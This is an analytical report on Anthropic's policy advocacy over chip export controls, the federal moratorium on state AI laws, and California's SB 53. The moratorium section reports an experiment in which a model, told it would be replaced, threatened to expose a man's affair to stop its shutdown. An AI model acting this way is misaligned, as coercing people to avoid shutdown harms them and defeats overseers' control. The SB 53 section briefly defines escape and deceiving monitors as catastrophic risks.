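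Anthropic then tightened its own rules. It already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through foreign subsidiaries. In September, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than half owned by firms based in China or another restricted country, wherever it operated. The main reason given was that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or help the intelligence services, but the post also mentioned distillation and competition with American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first such restriction by an American AI company. An executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

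The next dispute was over the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. On 2 December 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra, testified before a Senate subcommittee (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra 2025). He said the administration had been right to refuse sales of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, and urged it to refuse sales of the H200 too. He also asked for tighter controls on chipmaking machines and an end to Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

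President Trump approved H200 sales less than a week later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue in return. At the World Economic Forum in January, Amodei compared the decision to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Semafor pointed out that Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic.

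In June 2026 Amodei backed two bills before Congress. MATCH would press allied countries to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking machines, and OVERWATCH would give Congress the chance to block sales of advanced chips to China. He called them a good first step towards a coalition of democracies that would share chips and machines and deny them to adversaries. That month the administration also imposed export restrictions on Anthropic, telling it to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 model. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* criticised the move. Anthropic had asked in 2025 for export restrictions on some model weights, but none this broad.

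Smuggling came up again in the Senate on 3 December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Banking Committee. Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had never acknowledged before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the committee also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

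Anthropic warned about both smuggling and remote access in 2025, and its account of the problem has held up well. Its influence on policy is harder to identify. The administration agreed with Anthropic about the H20 for only about three months, and was already refusing Blackwell sales when Chhabra praised it for doing so. The main controls date from October 2022 and had support from both parties before Anthropic began its campaign. Congress may still pass the bills Anthropic favours, but the company would be one of many supporters.

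### Whether the controls have widened the gap

The evidence for a gap in computing power is much stronger than the evidence for a gap in the models' abilities.

| Measure | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing used to train leading models since late 2021 | US fivefold a year, China threefold | Epoch AI, cited by Anthropic |
| Best chips, December 2025 | American chips about four times as capable and made in perhaps a hundred times the quantity | Chhabra |
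| Huawei's total computing output as a share of Nvidia's | 4 percent in 2026, 2 percent in 2027 (forecast) | Anthropic |
| Lag of DeepSeek's V3, January 2025 | 7–10 months | Amodei |
| Lag of the best Chinese models, May 2026 | At least several months | Anthropic |

At the growth rates in the first row, the American advantage in training compute would grow by two-thirds a year, more than quadrupling in three years. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the controls worked. But the Chinese slowdown began in late 2021, about a year before the broad controls of October 2022. Earlier restrictions on Huawei and on chipmaking machines may explain part of it, as may a lack of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing at Chinese companies to both export controls and limited capital.

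Chinese developers say the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of supplying the restricted chips as "huge, really huge". These statements are somewhat more credible because, as Anthropic notes, Chinese officials and state media prefer to call the controls futile.

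In early 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind American models, and in May 2026 Anthropic put the best Chinese models at least several months behind. These estimates are too rough to show a small change, but they give no sign that the gap has widened much. Anthropic says Chinese companies kept up through smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. It thought the American lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the government closed these routes, which is plausible but untested. The controls may also have kept the gap from closing, which would be a success, but no one can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips.

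Anthropic has sometimes claimed more than its evidence supports. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had not faced much tighter resource limits than American developers, so its success did not show that the controls had failed. Three months later, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) discussed DeepSeek under the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work". If DeepSeek had nearly enough chips, its progress is weak evidence either way about whether the controls work.

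### Whether a lead buys time

For a company that warns about the dangers of AI, the most important argument for export controls is that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. Anthropic's paper *2028* argued that when American and Chinese companies are neck and neck, the companies feel pressure to release models faster and with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk, and that developers could slow down by this much without giving up the American lead. In November he repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

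Simple arithmetic shows why he wants both. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep up their pace, American developers who lose a year to extra safety work will fall six months behind. If the Americans start with an 18-month lead, they will still be six months ahead. The slowdown might reduce their lead by less than a year, because Chinese companies that rely on distillation would have less to copy.

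The argument depends on the United States using its lead for safety, but Anthropic has also given lawmakers a reason to use it to build AI faster. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. By September 2026 he was citing the same process as a main reason to slow down. The United States can't use the same months both to speed up and to slow down, and the export controls don't determine which it will choose.

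Critics of the whole approach say it feeds the race it is supposed to make safer. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington has adopted a winner-takes-all view of AI that raises the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. Anthropic says in *2028* that it dislikes the word "race" because there is no finish line. It also says that it supports talks with Chinese experts and that these go best when the United States is far ahead. But Chhabra had told the Senate that "the race is ours to lose", and Amodei had written of a "commanding and long-lasting lead". Chinese officials have little reason to slow down for a country that openly plans to keep them behind. Still, the controls haven't made cooperation impossible, since the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026 while the controls were in force.

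The rhetoric may do more harm in the United States. Anthropic warns that fear of China makes governments reluctant to regulate AI. By repeatedly telling Congress how close behind China is, Anthropic adds to that fear, and other developers can use that fear to argue against the safety laws Anthropic wants.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the controls cost American companies sales and might be accelerating China's progress, because a shortage of chips had pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. The Washington Examiner opinion article *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* criticized Amodei and recommended flooding China with American chips that are better than its own but short of the best, so that Chinese companies would depend on American technology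 and have less reason to buy from Huawei.

On efficiency, Amodei answered that every developer looks for such savings and that those with more chips gain more from them. A company with more computing power can also run more experiments and find more improvements. This argument is convincing, though limited. A company that is short of chips may try harder to use them efficiently, but if it publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, rivals can apply them on a larger scale.

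Anthropic points out that China began its large state chipmaking programmes years before the controls and still can't produce enough advanced chips. Chhabra told the Senate that the Chinese government wants independence from foreign technology in any case, so it would buy American chips only until it no longer needed them. Huawei's 910C, due in 2025, did about half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200 from 2024. Anthropic also cited an estimate that only about 20 percent of Huawei's 910B chips came off the production line without defects, with no improvement between 2020 and 2025.

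These figures depend at least as much on the controls on chipmaking machines as on those on chips. A ban on American chips gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei can't serve them if it is also denied the best machines. If the United States restricted chips but not the machines, the critics would probably be right. MATCH is therefore at least as important as the better-known disputes over the H20 and H200.

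The value of the controls also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the 2030s will be too late to affect who builds it first. If it arrives much later, the United States may have given up sales and influence for a temporary advantage.

### Anthropic's own interest and the Gulf investment

Export controls also help Anthropic's business by holding back competitors that sell cheaper models. Anthropic noted in its 2025 comment that a shortage of chips was limiting American developers, and every chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is one that an American company might buy. Jones (2026), a policy specialist at Failure-First AI Research, examined the requests in *2028* for commercial self-interest. Jones found that tighter chip controls would mostly enforce and extend existing policy, but that on distillation,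 where the law is unsettled, Anthropic was trying to define the offence. According to Jones, the request that most clearly served Anthropic's own interest was for the government to promote exports of American AI.

Self-interest doesn't explain the whole record. Anthropic gave up Chinese-owned customers though no law required it to, and it has repeatedly attacked the business of Nvidia, which supplies the AI industry and invests in Anthropic. A developer that cared only about profit could have supported the controls quietly and kept those customers.

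Anthropic's search for investment in the Gulf is a harder test. In a message leaked in July 2025, Amodei told employees that the company would seek money from the region. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called this an ethical reversal, because Anthropic had previously opposed taking money from authoritarian governments. Amodei accepted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he wrote that the region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He added that other companies seemed willing to train their largest models in the Gulf, which already put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

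He still opposed large training centres in the Gulf because, as with H20 sales to China, he thought authoritarian governments could use control of the hardware to gain military power or put pressure on democracies. He saw investment differently, since a purely financial stake would not give them that control. He conceded that investors might gain some influence over a company that hoped for more of their money later, and proposed to refuse if they asked for anything beyond a return. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September, the same month the company cut off its Chinese-owned customers.

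The distinction is sound as far as the export controls go, since a shareholder in Doha can't train a model on Anthropic's chips. But the investment still speeds up AI, because it pays for more computing and more capable models. Amodei's main reason for accepting it, that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier, could also justify almost any source of funds, and it becomes more persuasive as the company's rivals become less scrupulous.

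## The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws, May 2025 to spring 2026

Anthropic lost most of its arguments with the Trump administration over chips, but it was on the winning side in the summer of 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Republican leaders in Congress wanted the ban, while Anthropic and officials in every state opposed it.

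### What the moratorium would have blocked

The moratorium was a 450-word section of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 22 May 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in Tuquero 2025, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she would have voted no if she had known the section was there.

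The ban exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. It also exempted requirements that applied equally to comparable systems without AI, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains. A state could still have used a general law against deceptive practices when a chatbot deceived customers, but it could not have enforced a law written specifically for AI, such as SB 1047. States could still have passed such laws, but according to an analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee, they were unlikely to do so if they couldn't enforce them.

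State lawmakers had filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and 28 states had adopted at least 75 measures in total. Most of the new laws dealt with particular uses of AI, in areas such as health care, elections and government. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) also lists children's online safety and developer transparency among the areas at risk.

The Senate could not copy the House text because Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of such bills. So on 5 June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition for federal money. A state would have to suspend its AI laws to receive grants from a $42 billion programme to extend broadband to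 places without it. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy described the condition as covering additional grants from the programme, while Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it held all $42 billion hostage.

Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz treated the ban as a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Microsoft, the Commerce Secretary, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also argued for it. OpenAI and Google pushed for it as well, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

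### Preemption with and without a federal standard

Supporters of preemption say that AI development is a federal matter because it crosses state borders and affects national security. They add that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. Cruz said that a patchwork of state laws would drive developers abroad and cause America to lose the AI race to China. Early rules for a new technology can also be hard to undo, and Anthropic had made a similar point about SB 1047.

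Opponents of the ban answer that the burden of state laws is mostly hypothetical. Bullock (2025), of the research group LawAI, writes in *AI Federalism* that most state AI bills never become law and that the laws in effect at the time placed no significant burden on developers. Opponents also say that states can act while Congress is deadlocked, and that a ten-year ban would have kept states from responding to harms nobody had foreseen.

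The strength of these arguments depends on what replaces the state laws. Bullock compares the moratorium with two older federal statutes. One forbids states from adding their own requirements for medical devices, but also regulates those devices in great detail. The other, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, is closer to the moratorium because it overrode state rules and reduced federal ones at the same time. But it did so only for airlines' rates, routes and services, and didn't affect state laws on airport zoning or damaged luggage. The moratorium would have suspended almost all state laws written for AI without replacing them, which Bullock calls unprecedented.

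He thinks Congress should instead preempt state law one issue at a time, after deciding how to regulate each one. The United States did this with electricity. Towns regulated it first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress stepped in in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on sales across state lines. Nobody could have drawn the boundaries between local, state and federal authority when the first homes got electric light. On the same principle, a federal law that made frontier developers publish their safety plans could override state laws on safety plans, but it should not affect state laws on self-driving cars.

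Bullock agrees with the supporters that frontier AI development would ideally be a federal responsibility. But a federal law can be weak and still override stronger state laws. Later in 2025, California's attorney general wrote to Congress that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. For catastrophic risk, a weak federal law that overrides state laws could be worse than no federal law, because it would stop California from regulating the companies based there.

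### Amodei's essay of 5 June 2025

Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against the moratorium by the end of May, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June, the day Cruz released the Senate version.

The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that in the essay Amodei called the reasons for the moratorium understandable, since inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and weaken the country against China. But he thought ten years was far too long for a technology that might fundamentally change the world within two. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the ban would give the country "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

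To show why someone had to be able to act, he described an experiment on Anthropic's newest model. The experimenters gave it access to a man's emails and told it that it would soon be shut down and replaced by a newer model. It threatened to tell the man's wife about his affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Amodei proposed that the White House and Congress write a national transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models. They would also have to disclose how they planned to reduce the risks and what they had done after testing to make sure a model was safe. Until Congress adopted the standard, states could pass their own laws if those laws covered only transparency and were not too prescriptive. The national standard could then supersede them.

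Amodei was therefore defending state regulation only as a stopgap. This left him open to criticism from both sides.

People who wanted less regulation thought he was being naive about the states, or self-serving. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who liked the idea of a national transparency rule but said fifty state versions would be burdensome and might even make models harder to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which has funding from technology companies, objected that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency. They included audits and assessments of algorithms, and some carried criminal penalties. He thought the choice was between a light federal rule and intrusive state ones.

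Mittelsteadt's objection is the weaker of the two. If the state laws are similar, a developer can write one safety plan that meets the strictest of them and publish it everywhere. Compliance becomes a serious burden only if states require incompatible tests or formats. Chilson's objection is harder to answer because Amodei described the kind of state law he wanted but had no way to hold states to it, and defeating the moratorium would protect the laws he disliked along with the ones he liked. He evidently thought this was a smaller risk than having no rules for ten years.

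The opposite criticism is that he offered too much. He was willing to let a federal transparency law displace state regulation, though ten months earlier he had told Governor Newsom that transparency alone was not enough. Depending on its wording, such a law could have prevented California from ever requiring the independent audits in SB 1047.

In Amodei's defense, he presented transparency as a first step that would help Congress decide whether to do more. He may also have meant that federal law would override only state transparency laws, which would be close to the matching that Bullock recommends. His essay left much to be settled in a law that had not been written.

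### How the Senate removed the ban

Trump wanted to sign the bill by 4 July. With every Democrat opposed, Republicans could pass it with no more than three of their senators voting against it, and at least four had told Bloomberg Government they had doubts about the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to get the moratorium removed. Tennessee had a new law protecting musicians from unauthorised use of AI. Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans also valued their own states' AI laws or disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk.

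Cruz nearly saved the moratorium by agreeing with Blackburn to cut it to five years and exempt certain state laws. But Cantwell attacked the compromise as a new shield for technology companies against lawsuits and state regulation, and Blackburn withdrew from it during the all-night session that began on 30 June. She feared that the wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and she wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy online before it blocked state AI laws (Hendrix 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

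Blackburn and Cantwell then proposed deleting the section. Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn insisted on a recorded one. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and Cruz voted to remove it. The rest of the bill passed 51 to 50.

The outcome was less certain than the 99–1 vote suggests. Once the compromise had failed, supporters of the ban had little to gain from voting for something that was going to lose. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the Senate might well have passed a five-year ban.

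### How much Anthropic contributed

Most of the opposition formed without Anthropic. South Carolina's attorney general and the state securities regulators objected on 16 May, before the House voted and almost three weeks before Amodei's essay. On 3 June, 260 legislators from all fifty states signed a letter against the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, written from the Democrats' side, counts 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. The child-safety group Common Sense Media helped run a poll in which 59 percent of voters opposed the moratorium.

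These opponents were better placed than Anthropic to persuade the senators who mattered. A Republican senator can ignore a Californian AI company more easily than the Republican governor of their own state. Blackburn's stated reasons concerned children and artists, not the dangers of frontier models. Cruz blamed the defeat on Newsom, China and a teachers' union leader, among others. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* does not quote Anthropic.

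Anthropic also spent fairly little on lobbying at the time. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $360,000 and OpenAI spent $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A year later, Anthropic was spending $1.6 million a quarter.

The industry argued that AI companies could not cope with state laws. Anthropic could counter this in a way that attorneys general and parents' groups could not, because it was a leading AI company and was prepared to live with those laws. This may have reassured a senator worried about China. It would have meant less to Blackburn or Hawley, who already saw the moratorium as a favour to big technology companies.

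The Senate would very probably have removed the moratorium without Anthropic. The company's private lobbying might have changed a vote or two, but the public accounts contain no evidence that it did. Albergotti wrote a month before the vote that opposing the bill might not be necessary, because it faced high hurdles in Congress and the courts. He thought Anthropic's best chance of influence would have been with the White House, over executive orders.

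By then Anthropic was losing that chance. Albergotti reported that Trump's AI staff had come to see the company as an obstacle and complained about its hiring of former Biden officials. The same White House controlled chip exports, and Anthropic badly wanted a say in them. The company took a political risk by opposing a ban that most of its large competitors supported. This is good evidence that it uses its access for more than its own convenience, but it does little to show that the access changed the result.

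### The defence bill

By October, Amodei was playing down the disagreement. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he wrote that Anthropic had "respectfully disagreed with a single proposed amendment", which would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative. He said the company had long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but had supported a California bill, SB 53, because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

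Republicans tried again the next month. On 17 November, news came out that House leaders might add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress always passes. Trump backed the idea the next day (Alvarez 2025: *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a letter urging his colleagues to oppose the whole defence bill if it contained the provision (Senator Markey's office 2025).

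The sponsors had not published their text by late November, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it included any federal rules. Bullock thought a last-minute addition to a must-pass bill would probably resemble the summer's moratorium. Under the position Amodei had set out in October, Anthropic would have opposed such a measure but could have supported one that included a serious national standard.

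Some Republicans objected again. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) reports that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said on 2 December that supporters were looking for other places to pass the measure. Anthropic's influence is even harder to find here than in the summer, because the politicians who stopped the provision had already opposed the idea once and could cite the 99–1 vote.

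That vote had also led more politicians to accept that preemption would have to come with federal rules. Amodei had said so in a June essay, but a simpler explanation for the shift is that Republicans needed about seven Democratic senators to pass a bill outside the budget procedure, and those senators would want something in return.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump did not wait for Congress. Days after Amodei had gone to Washington to repair relations with the administration, a visit that Semafor reported, the president signed an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December. The text in the Federal Register (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and until one exists it uses federal agencies against the states in several ways:

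- The Attorney General would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and the listed states would lose some of their remaining broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
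- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

The second of these revived the funding condition that the Senate had rejected in July, though only as far as existing law allowed. The law firm Kelley Drye points out in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that the order does not itself preempt any state law. Another firm, Gibson Dunn, advised companies to assume that states would go on enforcing their laws (*President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, 2025). In November 2026, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting the administration's preemption efforts, arguing that no president or agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

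Amodei's objection to the moratorium also applies to the order, which targeted state laws before any national standard existed. The order particularly threatened the transparency laws he favoured. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of their right to free speech, and a transparency law could fit that description.

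The proposed disclosure standard superficially resembled what Amodei had asked for, but the order didn't say what developers would have to disclose, and the commission could decide against having a standard at all. An agency could also have written a very weak standard and used it to displace stronger state laws.

### The White House's proposals of March 2026

The order also told the president's advisers to draft a law for Congress. The result was the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations with no legal force. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It went furthest on the companies that train models, saying states should not regulate AI development at all. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, control over where data centres go, and rules for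 their own use of AI.

The framework went beyond a bare moratorium by asking for federal rules to protect children and to prevent unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. But it had almost nothing on catastrophic risk. It recommended that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models, partly by consulting the developers. It did not ask Congress to require anyone to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an incident, and it opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

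The framework fails the test in Amodei's essay because it would have overridden state laws without the national transparency standard he wanted in place first. It would also have barred states from penalising developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. That conflicts with Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in 2024, when the company partly accepted this kind of liability.

Blackburn published a draft two days before the White House published its own. The two drafts had broadly the same priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Her opposition in July had depended on what Congress offered in return for preemption, much as Amodei's had, although she and Amodei wanted different things.

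Congress passed neither plan that spring. In June, a new House draft proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Anthropic told Congress that month not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and its own draft bill also contained a preemption clause, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Anthropic was now asking for more than the transparency standard Amodei had been ready to accept a year earlier.

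## SB 53 and the state transparency laws, 2025–2026

On 29 September 2025, while Congress was debating whether to stop states from regulating AI, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier. Senator Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed exactly a year before. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the new law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

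### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller companies above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they don't need a safety plan.

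A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company decides how to address each topic, so a developer with lax tests can comply by describing them accurately and carrying them out.

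With each new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

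The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
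- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition, as worded, would seem to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directed a model step by step, because a person was supervising the model. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack if it caused at least $500 million in damage.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so if a foreign government stole a developer's most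 capable model, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

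Only the Attorney General can seek a fine, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety plan. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### What California dropped from SB 1047

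The table compares what the legislature passed in 2024 with what became law.

| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as enacted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training cost | More than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Property damage that counts as catastrophic | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
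| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
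| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Fines without harm or an imminent threat | No | Yes |
| Special whistleblower protection | Employees in general | Employees who work on safety risks |

Lansing calls SB 53 "far weaker" than SB 1047, and a comparison of the two bills supports this. The law firm Steptoe also highlights that SB 53 lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and audits. SB 53 is tougher in only two ways: the state can fine a company before anyone is harmed, and companies have less time to report the most urgent incidents.

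SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's letter of July 2024 than to the bill the legislature passed that year. It has no standards board or identity checks, and it uses the 15-day deadline Anthropic had proposed. It protects whistleblowers more broadly than Anthropic wanted then, but it omits the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered in place of state standards. Because SB 53 leaves existing negligence law unchanged, a developer with a poor plan faces less legal risk under it than it would have under Anthropic's proposal.

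SB 53 also casts doubt on Newsom's main stated reason for the veto, his objection to thresholds based on size and cost. It keeps the vetoed bill's computing threshold and exempts companies with lower revenue from most of its duties. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

### The endorsement of 8 September 2025

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of experts on frontier AI, which delivered its final report in June 2025. The group recommended more transparency about safety practices, mandatory incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Wiener wrote these recommendations into a bill that was already before the legislature. The Senate had passed a version by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, and the Assembly then added requirements for safety plans,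 transparency reports and incident reports. The final amendments were made on Friday 5 September, and Anthropic announced its support the following Monday. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to back the bill.

Anthropic (2025) gave Washington's slowness as one reason for supporting SB 53, and praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That was a harsher judgement of SB 1047 than the one Amodei had sent Newsom in 2024. Anthropic's main argument was that as models become more powerful, competition may pressure companies to cut back their safety work and say less about it, and that a law requiring every large developer to disclose the same things reduces the advantage of doing so.

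The company also warned that the computing threshold could miss some powerful models, and asked that developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards and that regulators be able to update the rules. An earlier version of the bill had gone some way towards allowing such updates. According to the sponsors' letter to legislators, it gave the Attorney General power to redefine "large developer" by regulation. Anthropic did not ask for audits or liability, or repeat Amodei's warning from the year before that transparency alone was not enough.

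Trade associations led the public opposition. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the opponents on 9 September, but none of the leading AI developers. It didn't list Anthropic among the supporters, although Anthropic had endorsed the bill the day before. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, argued in a letter that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that detailed reports could expose business secrets and help malicious users. It also criticized a $100 million training-cost threshold that the final bill no longer contained. About a week before Anthropic's endorsement, executives at Andreessen Horowitz had warned that state AI laws might violate the Constitution by restricting trade between states.

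The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September. The first count was 45 to 7, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 votes in favour. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The bill needed 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so Anthropic's endorsement is very unlikely to have decided either vote.

Newsom's signature was less certain, because he had vetoed Wiener's previous bill after it passed both houses comfortably. An endorsement from a company that would have to obey the law may have made signing easier. But SB 53 also carried out the advice of a working group of experts Newsom had chosen, which was a stronger reason to sign. Wiener's office and the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, based their case for the bill on the group's report. Their statements do not mention Anthropic,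 though they probably wrote them before it took a position. In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

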